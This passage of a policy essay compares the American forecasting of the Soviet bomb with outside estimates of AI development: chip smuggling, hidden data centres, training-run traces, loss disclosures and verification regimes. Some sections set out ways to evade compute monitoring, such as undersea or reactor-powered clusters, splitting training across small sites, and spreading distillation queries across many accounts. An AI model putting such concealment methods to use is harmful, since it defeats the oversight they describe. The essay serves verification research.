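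That study estimates the smuggling in two ways. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that smugglers diverted about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that roughly a quarter of all smuggling becomes public, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and allows for false or exaggerated allegations. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

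The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because some cases appear in both. Epoch also based the detection rate partly on analogy, using evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the first estimate would be much higher.

Purchase records can show how restricted chips reach buyers without showing how many there are. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), based on Chinese procurement contracts from a six-and-a-half-month period, identifies at least 56 restricted American chips bought by universities and research institutions, often within large orders for many other products. The chips cost about $1.7 million in total. But smuggled chips still need power and a building, and buyers' plans are sometimes public. Quartz reported that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips.

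To estimate production of chips inside China, analysts have returned to a method much like the one used for uranium. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory falls from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. An analyst who looked only at memory would think Huawei had closed most of the gap, when it had closed about half. ORE's analysts made a similar mistake when they treated ore as the bottleneck after the Soviets already had enough for a first bomb.

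### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer find it. For each size, they worked out what cooling equipment the site would need and how many other buildings it might resemble.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines |
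| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Part of their evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and they provide little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

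A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing each year. Ten megawatts of B200s already amounts to about 12,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips using the same 10 megawatts could do about four times as much computing after three years.

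Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals the site, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They base this range on judgement rather than calculation and stress that it is very uncertain. They also suggest the million or so untraced chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is of little use, because a million H100s would draw about 1,500 megawatts, more than any site Epoch has found, and the power supply would be far easier to notice than the missing chips.

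A government might be able to hide the power supply of a smaller site. Scher and Thiergart point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. A reactor like that could run the 100-megawatt site in the example without a grid connection, so the site would not appear in electricity records.

A government could also hide the heat, at a cost. Kurchatov put the Soviet plutonium works beside a lake so that the water would absorb its heat, and Teague and colleagues examined whether putting a whole AI data centre under the sea would do the same. They considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Power cables of that capacity are routine, and seawater cools the chips well. Thermal cameras would probably not detect the warmer water unless it was shallow and calm.

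Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the work about every three hours. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and cleaning parts by hand. The builders could install many spares, but training would still take longer.

A government hiding a cluster underwater would also have to build it without being noticed. One company advertises underwater pods of about 1 megawatt, so the cluster would take 150 to 200 of them. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can observe the shipyards, and the cable ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues therefore think a government would be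 more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

Some of the best methods for estimating another country's AI development require its cooperation. Its government can refuse access to electricity records and turn away surveillance aircraft, though not satellites. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute on their own.

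### Whose computing it is, and what it is for

Even an exact figure for a site's capacity would not show who was using it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. The terms of such deals are often secret. Lawfare reports that buildings where several companies rent space account for roughly a fifth of global computing capacity.

A count of the chips inside China also underestimates the computing available to Chinese developers, because they can rent chips in other countries and train models on them over the internet. American export rules generally allowed this in April 2026. Epoch AI left such computing out of its smuggling estimate, which covers only chips that physically entered China. The Soviet programme had no equivalent, because it could not have used American reactors such as those at Hanford.

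The estimate also depends on what the chips are used for. Developers use them for training, experiments and answering customers' requests, and the buildings look the same in each case. If only a tenth of the 100-megawatt site's work was training, the central estimate would fall from 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations to 6.5 × 10²⁵, a larger change than any of the errors in the table. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but such a total does not show how much was spent on training.

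Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. This used to require extremely fast connections, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind method called Streaming DiLoCo that cuts the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold with similar results. The researchers tested it on models with billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which are small by leading developers' standards. If it works as well on larger models, a government could replace one 100-megawatt site with a hundred 1-megawatt sites that look like supermarkets from above. It would still need the same number of chips, so spreading them out would hide them better from satellites than from a count of chip sales.

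### How much computing a given ability takes

The estimators of 1949 could rely on the amount of plutonium in a bomb, about 6 kilograms for the early designs, but AI has no such constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

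These figures measure the cost of running a model, and they reflect cheaper chips and pricing changes as well as better methods. The compute needed to train a model may not fall as fast. But the figures show how quickly the capability implied by a given input can change. If costs fall 10-fold a year, they fall four-fold in about seven months. An outsider who misjudged a developer's methods by seven months could therefore make as large an error as all the uncertainty about power, chips and utilisation combined.

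Supporters of monitoring compute can reply that the leading developers also benefit from better methods, yet still build larger sites. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies would hardly spend tens of billions of dollars on a site if better methods could replace it. A developer with a hundredth of its rivals' compute is therefore unlikely to train the most capable model, and outsiders can identify the few organisations with enough compute to do so.

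The argument is much weaker for a developer that only wants to match what others have done. Suppose training a model takes 100 megawatts for 90 days, and the compute needed to train an equally good one falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as running costs have. A year later, a 90-day training run would take 10 to 20 megawatts, even without more efficient chips. After two years it would take 1 to 4 megawatts, in the range where Clymer's program missed every site.

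## Whether AI development has an event that can be detected from outside

Estimates of chips and power show what an AI developer could do, not what it has done. In September 1949 the Americans had evidence that the Soviets had actually exploded a bomb, because four things were true of the test:

- The Soviets needed to explode a bomb to be sure that it worked.
- The explosion released debris, which the wind carried across borders.
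- Only fission could have produced that debris.
- Chemists could use the debris to date the explosion and work out what the bomb was made of.

Whether a bomb needed testing depended on its design. The Americans dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that design. They did not trust a plutonium bomb until they had tested one, because explosives had to compress the plutonium very evenly. A Soviet programme that began with uranium might have had a usable weapon before anyone could detect it.

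AI developers also test their models, far more often than anyone tests bombs, but they do it by giving the model problems and marking its answers. This uses some chips for a while and releases nothing except heat. A finished model is a file that its developer could go on using in private. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

If the developer offers the model to the public, people in other countries can read its answers and use them to estimate roughly when it was trained. A model that accurately describes events from June must have been trained on text written in June or later. This gives only the earliest possible date, like the one the Navy's chemists got from rainwater in 1949, and a developer can make an old model look newer by training it further on recent text. Answers are also much less distinctive than fission products, since several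 models, or a person, could have written the same one.

### Five possible traces

| Trace | What it reveals | When it appears | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power pattern of a training run | That many chips are working in step, and for how long | During training | Other large computing jobs |
| Public release of a model | What that model can do | When the developer chooses | Nothing, but the developer may have a better model |
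| Results beyond any known model | A minimum level of ability | When someone publishes them | Human experts, or a known model given many more attempts |
| More AI-assisted cyberattacks | That attackers have useful tools | After the tools have spread | Cheap open models, stolen accounts, better reporting |
| Distillation queries in a rival's logs | Who may be copying, and which abilities | Before the copy is finished | Heavy customers, researchers, safety testers |

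An electricity company could probably tell a large training run from the work of answering customers' requests, and would know about the run while it was still going on. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. It also drops when a fault stops the run. Meta's engineers saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. When chips answer customers' requests, their power use tends to follow the time of day instead.

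But someone has to measure the power near the site, whereas the Americans collected Soviet debris thousands of kilometres away. The pattern may also disappear even if nobody tries to hide it. Sudden swings in power strain the grid, so developers have reason to smooth them with batteries or by giving idle chips work to do. Developers also now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. The chips spend much of that time generating answers, so their power use looks a lot like that of chips serving customers.

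A public release is much better evidence of ability. METR, a non-profit, tests public models on tasks it has also given to skilled people. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, if a developer held every model back for six months, its best model would have a time horizon about three times as long as that of its best public model.

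Outsiders can learn about an unreleased model from its results if the developer publishes them. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI has identified the point in development when one of its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model, but they cannot tell from it how many attempts the model made or when its training ended. Companies publish such work for the credit, while a secret government programme would have good reason to withhold it.

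Cyberattacks are more like the radioactive debris from a bomb test, because they reach other countries without the developer's permission and the victims keep the logs. Investigators might infer from the speed and number of attacks that software was running them, but they would find it harder to identify the model responsible. A rise in attacks would show that capable tools had spread, perhaps long after someone first built them. A government that used its best model on only a few important targets would barely change the total number of attacks.

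Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, leaves traces before the new model is released. The developer has to send the original model a great many questions, and the company that runs it can look for accounts asking them systematically. But the developer can spread a million questions among 1,000 accounts over 50 days, which comes to 20 a day for each account, no more than an ordinary customer might ask. If the original is an open model that anyone can download, the company that made it has no logs of the questions.

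A distilled model may also pick up the original model's habits or call itself by the original's name. This suggests copying, but the web is now full of AI-written text, and a developer can collect some of it by accident. AFOAT-1's contaminated filter boxes had caused a similar false alarm. Signs of distillation also reveal only developers who are behind, because a developer building the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy.

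None of these traces identifies a specific event the way the debris did. An analyst could sometimes combine them, for example by matching a three-month power pattern that ended in June with a model released in September, but this would not work for a model that the developer did not release.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that outsiders had not been able to see. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researchers note the probability it gave to the fourth. They do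 this for every token in a text the model has not trained on:

L = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. The table's last column converts OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news lists them, into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

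| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and under eight months at the new one.

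The early line averages two quite different periods. At its rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026, but it had already fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. So OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then improved quickly.

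Outsiders could have known quite a lot of this, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. People who followed OpenAI knew that it had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, known as Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining, applied the research it had saved up, and then used computing capacity it already had. gw thinks other explanations should have to improve on this one, but does not claim that it is certainly right.

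The account is plausible, but gw wrote it after seeing the graph. Lowenhaupt likewise found the date of the first Soviet reactor in the calcium specifications once he knew what to look for. Before 22 November an outsider could reasonably have inferred that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, but not that loss was falling seven times as fast. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which suggests that even well-informed rivals had been unsure. By then nine months had passed since the February turning point, and OpenAI had still not released the internal model on its chart.

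Tests of public models had not shown the same change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why loss broke from its trend while two indexes of AI ability, ECI and MCI, stayed on theirs. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The opposite had happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of ability sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. The clearest example comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came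 from reinforcement learning. An observer would have needed the capability indexes to detect this advance and the loss to detect the one in 2026.

Public data may have been enough to detect a speedup at Anthropic. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that the company's progress on ECI became roughly twice as fast in late 2025, and that anyone could see this without access to internal models. But the data are sparse and noisy, and are not enough to establish the cause. Many people credited AI's help with AI research, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

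### Disclosure and access

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company measured loss on its own private code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. The company also did not publish how much computing it used to train each model, which Raschka would still like to see. Without that information, outsiders cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips.

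Losses are even harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but the second splits it into 30 per cent more tokens. If the first has a loss of 0.76, the second will have a loss of about 0.58, well below the range where OpenAI expects new capabilities. Researchers can correct for the difference if they know how each company divides its text.

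Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, so one disclosure did lead to another. But he also described drawbacks to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a limit on development. Companies could respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, or by finding better training methods while they waited.

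Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since autumn 2026 can see more than either company publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on this kind of access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought the company's progress on well-specified tasks had probably sped up about twofold. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators with inside access could not be certain what it showed.

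Governments would have more trouble arranging such access to each other's laboratories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have the same worry, as the METR redactions show.

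Several proposals would have states check AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, which combine security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers. Cryptography could in principle let a country prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without handing over the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one such proof took 803 seconds on a single chip. At about 107 proofs a day, this is far too slow to check everything a data centre does.

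*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that many of the ideal technical methods do not yet exist, but argues that physical inspections can often take their place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes moving nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. Its main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest AI sites are, so inspectors would not have to search for them.

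Others doubt that the nuclear precedent applies to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because experts can independently check physical measurements against objective standards. Experts have no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

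*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about the risks. Others, such as the researcher Mauricio Baker, think verification may be manageable. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

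Part of this disagreement is about what inspectors would be verifying. They can count chips and buildings and measure electricity use, but a model's danger is not a physical quantity in that sense. An agreement to keep training below a certain number of operations could therefore borrow a good deal from nuclear practice, much more than an agreement not to build dangerous models could. But governments care mostly about the danger, and the number of operations becomes a poorer guide to it as training methods improve.

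### What would make an AI forecast right

Forecasters in the 1940s often did not make clear what they meant by "having the bomb". But nobody seriously disputed the date of the first Soviet test, so historians can measure the error of any forecast of a first explosion in months.

Gordin thinks forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is much harder than forecasting the Soviet bomb was. The Americans were watching one country try to build a device they had already built. Today many organisations are working in commercial secrecy on something whose characteristics nobody knows in advance. Forecasters can agree on a year for AGI while expecting quite different things to happen that year.

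People can also disagree about how capable AI is now. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, gave lengths more than 110 times those of either company. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals 18 months of progress and a factor of 110 about two years. Two people who agree on the pace of AI progress could therefore differ by two years on when it will reach a given level, because they measure it on different tasks.

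Part of Pachocki's forecast is specific. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about five to six months, and the company will know whether it has. He also expects new transformative capabilities in that range, but nobody could show this part to be wrong, because he says, in a passage Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

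To make a forecast that others can check, a forecaster has to choose an event and say who will decide whether it has happened. These are some of the possibilities:

| Event | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public model completes half of a fixed set of month-long tasks | Independent testers | Leaves out unreleased models and messier work |
| A developer's loss on a fixed text falls below 0.70 | The developer, or evaluators inside it | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
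| A training run exceeds 10²⁷ operations | Inspectors; outsiders only roughly | The ability gained from each operation keeps changing |
| AI does a developer's research as well as its human staff | Evaluators inside the company | Requires judgement, and the company may redact the evidence |

The last of these is closest to what many forecasters of advanced AI have in mind, and it would be the hardest for outsiders to observe. It resembles the start-up of the first Soviet reactor, which American analysts missed. But unlike the Soviets, who still had to explode a bomb at the end of their programme, a company whose AI had taken over its research would not have to do anything comparable. Outsiders might learn of the change only from the company itself or from its later models.
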